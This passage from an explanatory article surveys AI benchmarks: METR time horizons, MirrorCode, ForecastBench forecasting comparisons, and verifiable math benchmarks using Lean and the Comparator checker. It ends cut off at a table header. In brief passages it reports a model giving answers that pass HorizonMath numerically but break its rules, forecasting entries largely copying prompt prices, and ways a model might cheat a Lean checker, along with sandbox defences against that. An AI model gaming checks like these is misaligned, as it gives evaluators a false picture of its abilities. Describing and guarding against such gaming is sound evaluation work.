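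In METR's suite, tasks that take humans longer are generally harder for models. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 83 percent of the variation in average success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also finds that human time predicts AI difficulty well overall, but that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. In that range, a small improvement in a model can multiply its horizon several times, so a doubling of the horizon doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every task length.

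A model's time horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. This is sensible, but it makes the hours on the chart much less impressive than they look to professionals who compare them with their own working day.

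Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its staff's peers. The contractors it timed are an unusual group, since most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

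ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the measured growth. If METR did, the times it recorded for those tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks. The scale would then be compressed at the top, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

### Guessed times for the longest tasks

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in suite 1.1 and relied on estimates for the other 26. It calculates that 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length, and 80 percent of single timed attempts within a factor of 3. The tasks listed as longest therefore include a disproportionate number of overestimates, so strong models' horizons are probably too long. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent 50 percent horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent. Its simulation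 of the errors suggested reductions of 25 to 40 percent for Opus 4.6, though METR stresses that the uncertainty is very high.

Leaving out the people who failed creates an error in the other direction. Someone who gives up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished, so the task looks shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. The two adjustments are similar in size and opposite in direction, so it is unclear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

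Measuring more human completion times would help, but it becomes expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

### The 50 percent bar

An agent that fails half the time has limited use for work that is hard to check, so critics prefer to measure horizons at a higher success rate. Horizons at 80 percent are much shorter. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 percent horizon.

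This gap is larger than a simple model of failure predicts. The title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a comparison with radioactive decay, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work a task requires. The success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a fourth and a sixth. Part of the difference may come from the method, since METR's analysis suggests that errors in task lengths and stray failures on trivial tasks both make 80 percent horizons look too short.

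METR does not report a 99 percent horizon. In the worked example above, a model with a 4-hour horizon would reach 99 percent success on tasks of about 70 seconds. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many such short tasks, and one broken task could spoil the estimate. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, which had nearly the same doubling time in the original study. This is an assumption, because METR has no measurements at those higher rates.

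### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even the software tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin lists differences that Kwa and colleagues acknowledge: a program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes or require using a limited resource sparingly.

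Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This supports the trend more than the absolute values, although all the tasks compared were still scored automatically. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of running tests on it.

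OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents' estimated success rate on real internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. A logistic curve through the midpoints of the two length ranges crosses 50 percent at about 50 minutes for March and a little over two hours for October. METR had measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February.

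Ramez Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons, and the forecasts built on them, greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is widening. At the 80 percent success bar, he finds that OpenAI's horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend. The rough curves above are consistent with this, since their 80 percent points barely move, from about 13 minutes to 16. But their 50 percent point more than doubles in seven months, close to METR's pace. The curves can't settle whether he is right, because they rest on only two ranges of task length and both 80 percent points lie far outside those ranges.

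Naam's case is weaker on the absolute level, because OpenAI's task lengths probably reflect people who know the company's code, while METR's reflect outsiders. If outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long, as the contractors did on METR's own software fixes, two hours of an insider's work would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours, which would be enough to close the gap with METR's figure. But the ratio comes from one small experiment, and tasks without a clear goal may be harder for agents however their length is measured.

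A model's success rate also depends on the kind of work, and a single time horizon averages over these differences. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run trained models.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR looked for longer tasks that do not need a person to write a reference solution. In their benchmark MirrorCode, a model must rebuild an entire program without access to its source code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for biological data and cryptography. The model's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on tests, including some the model doesn't see. The original program supplies the correct outputs, and the designers can lengthen the tasks by choosing larger programs.

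By the time the MirrorCode benchmark was ready, models could already do much of it. In April 2026, METR published the preliminary results in *MirrorCode: Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks* (Rein, 2026). The designers added tests before the full launch in June, which Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251, where Epoch and METR estimate that a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and no model could complete the most complex programs. Epoch estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent.

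Epoch AI's leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs and omits the smaller ones. Models have to write each program in two languages, generally Go and Ada, and get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks. Ada is much less common than Go, so a model that has memorized a program's published code would still have to translate it into Ada. At $251 each, the 90 attempts would cost about $23,000 per model, though some attempts cost much more. One took 19 days and cost $2,600, so a complete result can arrive weeks after a model's release.

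MirrorCode measures longer work than METR's suite, but less precisely. The top of its 2-to-17-week estimate is 8.5 times the bottom, so the results can't be turned into a reliable horizon. The score is again a share of a fixed list, so it can saturate. The tasks are even better specified than METR's, because the original program defines the correct output. Few software projects begin with a finished version to compare against, so success is strong evidence that a model can sustain a long piece of work, but weaker evidence that it can decide what to build.

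### Tasks that need judgement

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It covers the kind of work that MirrorCode leaves out. The update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

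In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Developers train models on coding and mathematics partly because a program can check the answers, and a program could also check the answers to all of METR's earlier tasks. Progress on those tasks may therefore overstate progress on work whose quality is harder to check. The new tasks make this visible, but METR's staff have to help score them, and every model tested adds to the time this takes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said much more work is needed.

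## Asking for forecasts of events that have not happened

METR's researchers had to score by hand the tasks that call for judgement. Forecasting also takes judgement, but nobody has to grade the forecasts, because they can be checked against what happens. The organisers of a forecasting evaluation collect questions that will have a clear answer by a stated date. Many come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Others come from public data series, such as share prices or monthly counts of protests. Each model gives a probability for every question, and the organisers score these once the outcomes are known.

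Contamination is impossible while the outcome is unknown, but the organisers have to wait for the scores.

### The Brier score and its unknown best value

Most forecasting evaluations use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

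Suppose an event truly has probability p and the forecaster says f. The average score over many such events is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero when f equals p. Forecasters therefore do best on average by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and skill cannot reduce it. If events have a 70 percent chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21. A forecaster who says 90 percent for these events averages 0.25, the same as one who always says 50 percent.

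The best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are. Even a perfect forecaster would average 0.0475 on events that each have a 95 percent chance. Organisers cannot calculate the best achievable score for real questions, because each event happens only once and nobody learns its true probability. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that the best humans scored 0.081, and described this as 68 percent of the possible improvement over always answering 50 percent. That figure assumes that a score of zero is possible. If the lowest achievable score were 0.05, the humans would have made about 85 percent of the possible improvement.

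Saturation would be hard to recognise, because scores would stop improving whether the models had stalled or the remaining errors were all chance. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, argues that its evaluation avoids saturation because questions can keep getting harder. This works only if better research improves forecasts on the harder questions. A fair coin toss is as hard to predict as any yes-or-no event, but no amount of research can bring a forecaster's expected Brier score on it below 0.25.

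Luck also makes small differences in skill hard to detect without many questions. If events have a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who always says 70 will beat one who always says 60 by an average of 0.01 per question. On any one question, the better forecaster leads by 0.07 if the event happens and trails by 0.13 if it does not. The expected lead reaches significance at the 95 percent level after about 320 independent questions, or more if the questions concern related events.

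### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed to need little manual work. Every night a program adds questions to a bank, drops those that have resolved, and uses a language model to filter out poor ones. Every two weeks it draws a new round of questions from the bank. Rounds originally had 1,000 and now have 500.

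Half of the 500 questions are market questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. They come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the program gives priority to heavily traded ones. The other half are dataset questions, which the program writes by filling in templates from Wikipedia and from economic, financial and conflict databases. One example is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre medley world record a month later. Each market question requires one forecast, while each dataset question requires up to eight, for dates between a week and ten years away.

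The program builds each round ten days before the forecasts are due and stores the market price or data value for each question at that time, called the freeze value. There are two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests models without tools or the market price. On the tournament leaderboard, systems receive the price, and developers may use any tools or combination of models.

New entries wait 50 days before they appear on these leaderboards, because too few questions have resolved before then to give a reliable estimate. GPT-5 made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. Rankings still change after that. About 70 percent of entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there, according to the institute's analysis as summarised by Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. Dominus is a pseudonymous analyst from outside the institute who recomputed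 ForecastBench's market scores from its public data and code.

### The human baseline of 2024

In July 2024 the institute recruited 39 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 500 members of the public. Both groups worked on the same 200 questions, and each member of the public answered 20 of them in an hour. The superforecasters had nine days. They first answered 20 questions each on their own, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues scored the median forecast of each group.

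The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121, where lower is better. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when its prompt included the market price and 0.136 without it. The superforecasters' lead over the model was highly statistically significant.

The comparison is between a crowd and a single model, and a reader of the institute's 2025 results objected that a crowd's median usually beats any one of its members. The objection is weaker now because the leading systems draw on several forecasts too. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts from its Grok model. Cassi, a company that builds forecasting systems, had several models forecast and another model review their reasoning.

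Models did much worse when they had to judge two events together, such as the chance that both happen or that only one does. The best model scored 0.130 on a set that included such pairs, against 0.076 for the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues did not ask the humans about the pairs, but calculated their answers as if the two events were independent, which probably makes the human score worse than it should be. AI still seems to have a related weakness on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, is based on conversations with people at the institute, who thought AI trailed top superforecasters on these questions.

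### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Forecasters can get a better Brier score than their skill merits by answering easy questions. Since 2025, ForecastBench has corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score. For a market question, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

Suppose forecaster A answers two questions that the market considers nearly settled, and forecaster B answers two that it considers open.

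| Forecaster | Market price | Forecast | Event happened | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | Yes | 0.0225 | 0.0100 |
| A | 5% | 10% | No | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| B | 60% | 70% | Yes | 0.0900 | 0.1600 |
| B | 45% | 40% | No | 0.1600 | 0.2025 |

Forecaster A averages 0.016 and forecaster B averages 0.125, where lower is better. The market averaged 0.006 on A's questions and 0.181 on B's, so A was 0.010 worse than the market and B was 0.056 better. ForecastBench brings these differences back to the usual scale by adding the average difficulty of all market questions, which was about 0.077 in August 2026. A's adjusted score is 0.087 and B's is 0.021.

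Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. It treats each score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Suppose forecaster A averages 0.10 on one set of questions, B averages 0.16 on another, and C averages 0.12 on A's set and 0.20 on B's. B's set is then 0.08 harder. A beat C by 0.02 and B beat C by 0.04, so B is the better forecaster by 0.02.

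This is a form of linking. The institute uses it to compare current models with the superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in 2024 and have no questions in common with the latest models. On dataset questions, the institute makes this comparison through a chain of intermediate models, and an error at any link carries over to the next. In the institute's simulations, adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking of forecasters, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted scores.

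The method assumes that a harder question adds the same amount to everyone's score. Dominus tested this on market questions and found that it does not hold. When the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by about two thirds of a unit, so it is easier to gain on the market on questions where its forecast is uncertain. The effect on the human comparison was tiny, because the superforecasters' questions were not skewed in a way that would have given an advantage.

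Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index in place of the adjusted Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so that always answering 50 percent gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. The post first claimed that the index was strictly proper, but an addendum withdrew the claim. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so someone who believes the chance is 70 percent would maximise their expected index by answering 100. The index is also hard to compare across dates, because its value for the same forecasts changes with the question pool.

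### The finding of parity

In October 2025 the best model on the tournament leaderboard, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, behind the superforecasters at 0.081. By January 2026 systems from xAI and Cassi had cut the gap to 0.017, which would take about a year to close at the recent rate of progress. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's was the best of them and the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

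The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but a test can also fail to reject it because there is too little data.

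Half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on only 57 market questions, the ones from their round that had resolved by August 2026. Dominus calculates a 95 percent interval for their average advantage over the market on those questions. The interval is 0.034 wide, twice the overall gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems in January. It is reasonable to read these results as parity, but either side could have a modest lead.

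The institute similarly warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the statistical method for comparing AI systems with those predictions becomes less reliable over time. It said the results were more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with outperforming them. It also argued that ForecastBench is not saturated, because the superforecasters' median is only a reference point and AI systems may surpass it.

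The evidence was stronger on dataset questions, which favour anyone who can look up a lot of data quickly. A preliminary leaderboard scores new entries on those questions alone, typically after about ten days, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on it in July. Early rankings there can reverse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one was still ahead in mid-April.

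### Objections to the human baseline

About a week after the parity claim, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with humans who forecast once, two years earlier. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The two-year gap matters mainly because AI developers have had that time to tune their systems to the dataset templates, which the humans were seeing for the first time. Nothing suggests that superforecasters became much better in the meantime, except perhaps by using AI.

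The company also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and that research shows teams do better. The first claim is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues describe a group stage with discussion. But each question averaged about eight superforecasters, whereas Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The 2024 baseline probably understates what a well-organised team can do, by an unknown amount.

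A third complaint is that many market questions resemble dataset questions. One of Good Judgment's examples is whether one footballer will outscore another at the World Cup. The institute values market questions as evidence of judgement about unusual events, but if the complaint is right, a high score on them is weaker evidence of that judgement.

### The market price in the prompt

The most serious objection is that tournament entrants receive the market price and, because prediction markets are accurate, can score well by copying it instead of forecasting. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

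Dominus measured how much of the market score comes from the price given in the prompt. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without that price. They scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50 percent scores 50, and copying the price would have scored about 70.9. In August 2026 the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi had 76.6, while 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would have.

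The analysis also tested 527 entries individually against the market price. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse, and none scored significantly better after a correction for multiple testing. Dominus describes this as entrants losing to the price they were given, which overstates the result. The test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was about ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. An entrant that copied the price in the prompt could therefore be among the 442. The count of 204 out of 273 is a fairer comparison with what entrants saw, although it has no significance test.

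Two entries came close to establishing that they beat the newer price. Cassi led it by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017, and each lead was statistically significant when tested alone. Dominus argues that these two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That argument is sound for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark has always used as its reference, but much weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it led on largely the same data.

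Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100 percent, which left little room to beat the market. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of them mentioned the prices in their reasoning. Cassi's parity with the superforecasters on market questions therefore means that both improved on the market by similar, small amounts. It does not show how well either would forecast where no market exists.

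The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and the comparison could settle part of this. It also announced new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of yes or no. It does not appear to have published results from the round by early December.

### Other live evaluations

Metaculus has humans and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season, which avoids the frozen baseline. Developers enter their systems, called bots, in tournaments with $175,000 in prizes a year, and Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with a team of its professional forecasters. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

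Bots have quickly caught up with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the two using a score that is negative when the professionals do better and zero when the sides are equal. The bot team scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer difference was far from significant (p = 0.935), and the figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly six points either side of zero, so they don't show which side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.

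AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that both people and bots enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs placed second and fifth. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

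Other live benchmarks test different parts of forecasting. Prophet Arena gives models source material, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) argues makes the task considerably easier, because effective search is arguably the most important part of forecasting. FutureX tests agents, which can search and take other steps before they answer. A high rank on Prophet Arena is therefore mostly evidence of good reasoning from given material, while a high rank on an agent benchmark also depends on finding the material. Subject matter limits all these benchmarks to some degree. *AIA Forecaster* criticizes ForecastBench for asking about chess players' ratings and the Metaculus tournaments for asking about podcast rankings, which few decision-makers need to know.

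### Why tests on past events are less reliable

A ten-year question from the July 2024 round will not resolve until 2034, and the questions resolved so far tend to cover short periods. To get scores sooner, developers also run backtests, in which a model uses only information from before the outcome to forecast an event that has already happened. A backtest gives a score within hours, and developers can repeat it whenever they change the system.

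Later information is hard to keep out. Developers usually estimate a training cutoff from the data used in a model's first, largest stage of training, but later stages can add newer facts. If the model can search the web, a filter may admit an old page that has since changed or that shows recent headlines beside the article. The choice of questions can also leak later information, because someone who writes them afterwards tends to ask about things that turned out to matter.

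A little leakage can change a conclusion. Suppose a system's true Brier score is 0.103, the score of the best AI systems in March 2026, and it answers leaked questions perfectly. If one question in six leaked, its score would fall to 0.086, the superforecasters' score at the time. For such reasons Metaculus, in *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, distrusts papers that claim parity with superforecasters based on backtests, and notes that many of them admit to leaks.

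In July 2026, the *Financial Times* ran a more careful backtest of an AI system, with controls for training cutoffs, on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the system only matched the market and that its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. This agrees with the ForecastBench results, although the test covered only a few decisions.

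Backtests are safer for comparing two versions of one system, since both face the same leaks. Even then, the version that searches better may score higher because it finds more leaked pages.

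## Choosing unsolved problems whose answers can be checked

An unsolved mathematics problem has no answer key and no date by which its answer will be known, so evaluators need a way to recognise a correct solution without having seen one. They choose problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, require a proof that a computer can check, or ask experts to referee the work.

AI companies announce solutions to open problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures. Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many problems a company tried, and a list fixed in advance supplies that number. Using unsolved problems also protects against contamination, since a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist yet.

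### Objects that a program can test

Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems from such problems. It began in early 2026 with 14 problems and grew to 50 in July. Each asks for something concrete, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm, and has its own verifier, a program that tests the model's submission.

One of the problems concerns the symmetries of polynomials. The Galois group of a polynomial is the set of rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them. For z³ − 2, an example in the blog post *Third SAIR competition*, all six rearrangements of the three roots belong to the group. For z³ − 3z + 1, squaring any root and subtracting 2 gives another root. The only rearrangements that preserve this relation are leaving the roots alone and cycling them in either direction, so the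 group has three members.

Mathematicians want to know whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients. Between 1984 and 1989 they showed that this is true for 25 of the 26 sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases in the classification of finite groups. The one left was M23, which consists of 10,200,960 rearrangements of 23 objects. The task in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M23 and whose coefficients are whole numbers with fewer than 100 digits.

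Most wrong answers are easy to reject. Factoring the polynomial modulo a suitable prime gives the cycle lengths of one rearrangement of the 23 roots in its group. There are 1,255 possible patterns of cycle lengths, and only 12 occur in M23. The group of an ordinary polynomial contains every rearrangement of its roots, and about 94 percent of those have a pattern that M23 lacks, so the candidate usually fails at the first prime. A candidate that passes at many primes still needs an exact calculation, which the algebra program Magma can do with a standard command.

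Finding the polynomial was much harder. The standard method starts from a curve that covers a line 23 times, and it works when only one curve of the required type exists. Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, counted the curves for all 86 suitable types and found that none had exactly one. They took the type with the fewest curves above zero, which had seven, computed those curves numerically to at least 40 digits, and discovered that one of them could be described with rational numbers alone. They have no conceptual explanation for this. Their intermediate steps were not rigorous, but that doesn't matter because they checked the result exactly. The coefficients of the first polynomial they list have at most 14 digits.

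Some verifiers are less conclusive. Some problems require a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test in full. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that the verifier runs the submitted algorithm on particular numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

HorizonMath, which Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, has 113 problems, ten of them already solved and included for calibration. Many ask for an exact formula for a number that is known only as a decimal. One such number is defined by an integral and is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

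Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The program accepts a formula that matches the reference value to 20 digits, or to as many digits as the reference has if there are fewer. This one matched to 140.

A model can pass this check by computing the integral numerically instead of finding a formula. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers that contain numerical integration, hard-coded constants or other forbidden steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, gave 50 answers that were numerically right but broke the rules. So the score on these problems depends heavily on the checking model's judgement, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can wrongly accept or reject answers.

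HorizonMath also includes searches for objects that may not exist. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 grid in which each digit appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of digits exactly once. The task is to find three squares that are all orthogonal to one another, and nobody knows whether this is possible. A program can quickly check three proposed squares, but if no such squares exist, no submission can succeed, not even a proof that they don't exist.

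This one-sidedness excludes a great deal of mathematics. Dan Romik, one of the three mathematicians on the editorial board of Open Problems, explains in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that a disproof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, would suit the format, but a proof would not. Most open questions ask for a proof of a general statement. The problems that fit come mainly from combinatorics and number theory, and AI may be unusually good at them, so success on them may not carry over to other mathematics.

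### Proofs that a computer checks

Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős and a larger set called OEIS Open require a proof in Lean. The model receives a conjecture and must prove either the conjecture or its negation, so the task is fair even if the conjecture is false. It is unfair only if the conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

The first problem on Bloom's website of Erdős problems, which Paul Erdős dated to 1931, concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, with n = 4 and N = 8, and {3, 5, 6, 7} lowers N to 7. Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Powers of two give a fraction of one half, and the best construction before 2026 gave about 0.22.

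GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. No single set could have settled this, since each set only shows that the fraction can be as low as its own. A program that tests objects therefore could not have verified the result. Lean can verify Astra's argument, even though the argument does not show how large a set must be to reach a given fraction.

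A model might try to cheat by proving something else. In the Erdős example, it could redefine "different sums" so that no set qualified, and the conjecture would then be true for trivial reasons. FrontierMath Erdős guards against this with Comparator, a proof checker from the organisation that develops Lean:

1. The model works in an isolated environment without network access, and only the text of its proof leaves that environment. Tampering with its own copy of Lean therefore achieves nothing.
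2. Comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox, next to a trusted copy of the conjecture that the model cannot edit.
3. The theorem in the submission must be identical to the trusted copy, and so must every definition on which it depends.
4. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the model can't simply assume the result.
5. Comparator runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each logical step.

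The choice of checker can affect results slightly. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used an older checker, SafeVerify, which accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of 492 conjectures. Comparator rejected five of these because of an unusual defect in how the conjectures were written in Lean. It also accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of computing resources, bringing the total to 144.

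A proof checker cannot determine whether a Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Erdős problem 741 involves the density of a set of whole numbers (roughly, the share of all whole numbers it contains), which has several definitions. An earlier AI system disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Lean would accept both results, and only a person can decide which one answers Erdős's question.

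FrontierMath Erdős takes 50 of its 68 statements from Google DeepMind's public library of conjectures in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the library includes solved variants, and contributors are welcome to add short proofs of them, which test whether the definitions behave as intended. Epoch used AI to write the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed each one. The statements in OEIS Open have been checked less. They concern sequences of whole numbers, which are easier to state correctly than more abstract objects, but an AI system translated them and Adamczewski did not recheck them. He expects that some are wrong and that wrong ones tend to be easier to solve. The set is therefore better for comparing models than for counting discoveries.

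Requiring proofs in Lean also means that a model can find a correct argument and still fail. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Low scores on these sets may therefore understate mathematical ability. The sets also largely exclude areas of mathematics whose basic concepts are missing from the library, and some results that mathematicians value, such as a proof that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem.

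### Proofs that experts read

The First Proof project uses problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors have solved them but have not published the solutions, so every problem is known to be solvable. Referees still have to check the answers, because a problem can have several valid proofs and a correct one need not resemble the contributor's.

In the first batch, the organisers published ten problems, gave the public a week to work on them and did not grade the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal benchmark that ran from March to June 2026. The organisers gave ten new problems to four AI systems. One system failed to return an answer to one problem, which left 39 submissions. Two or three mathematicians read each submission without knowing who had written it, as they would for a journal. They considered novelty, exposition and citations as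 well as correctness, and could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a proof.

Referees can check any mathematics that people can read, including proofs that would be very hard to write in Lean, but they often disagree. To get a set of proofs with undisputed verdicts, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors, then every proof on which the referees differed. The second step cut the set from roughly 30 proofs to 16. Refereeing also takes a lot of work to repeat, since 39 submissions require at least 78 reports and each new AI system adds more.

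The results are also hard to compare over time. A third batch, released in October 2026, had new problems and a new scoring system, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining it with the second batch.

*First Proof* (2026) covers only what it calls the "final and most well-specified stage" of research, after someone has found the right question and the concepts needed to answer it. In the third batch, the contributors' solutions also had to fit within twelve pages. A success is evidence that a model can prove a result that is new to it but already known to someone else.

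| Set | Problems | What the model submits | Who or what checks it | Does every problem have a solution? |
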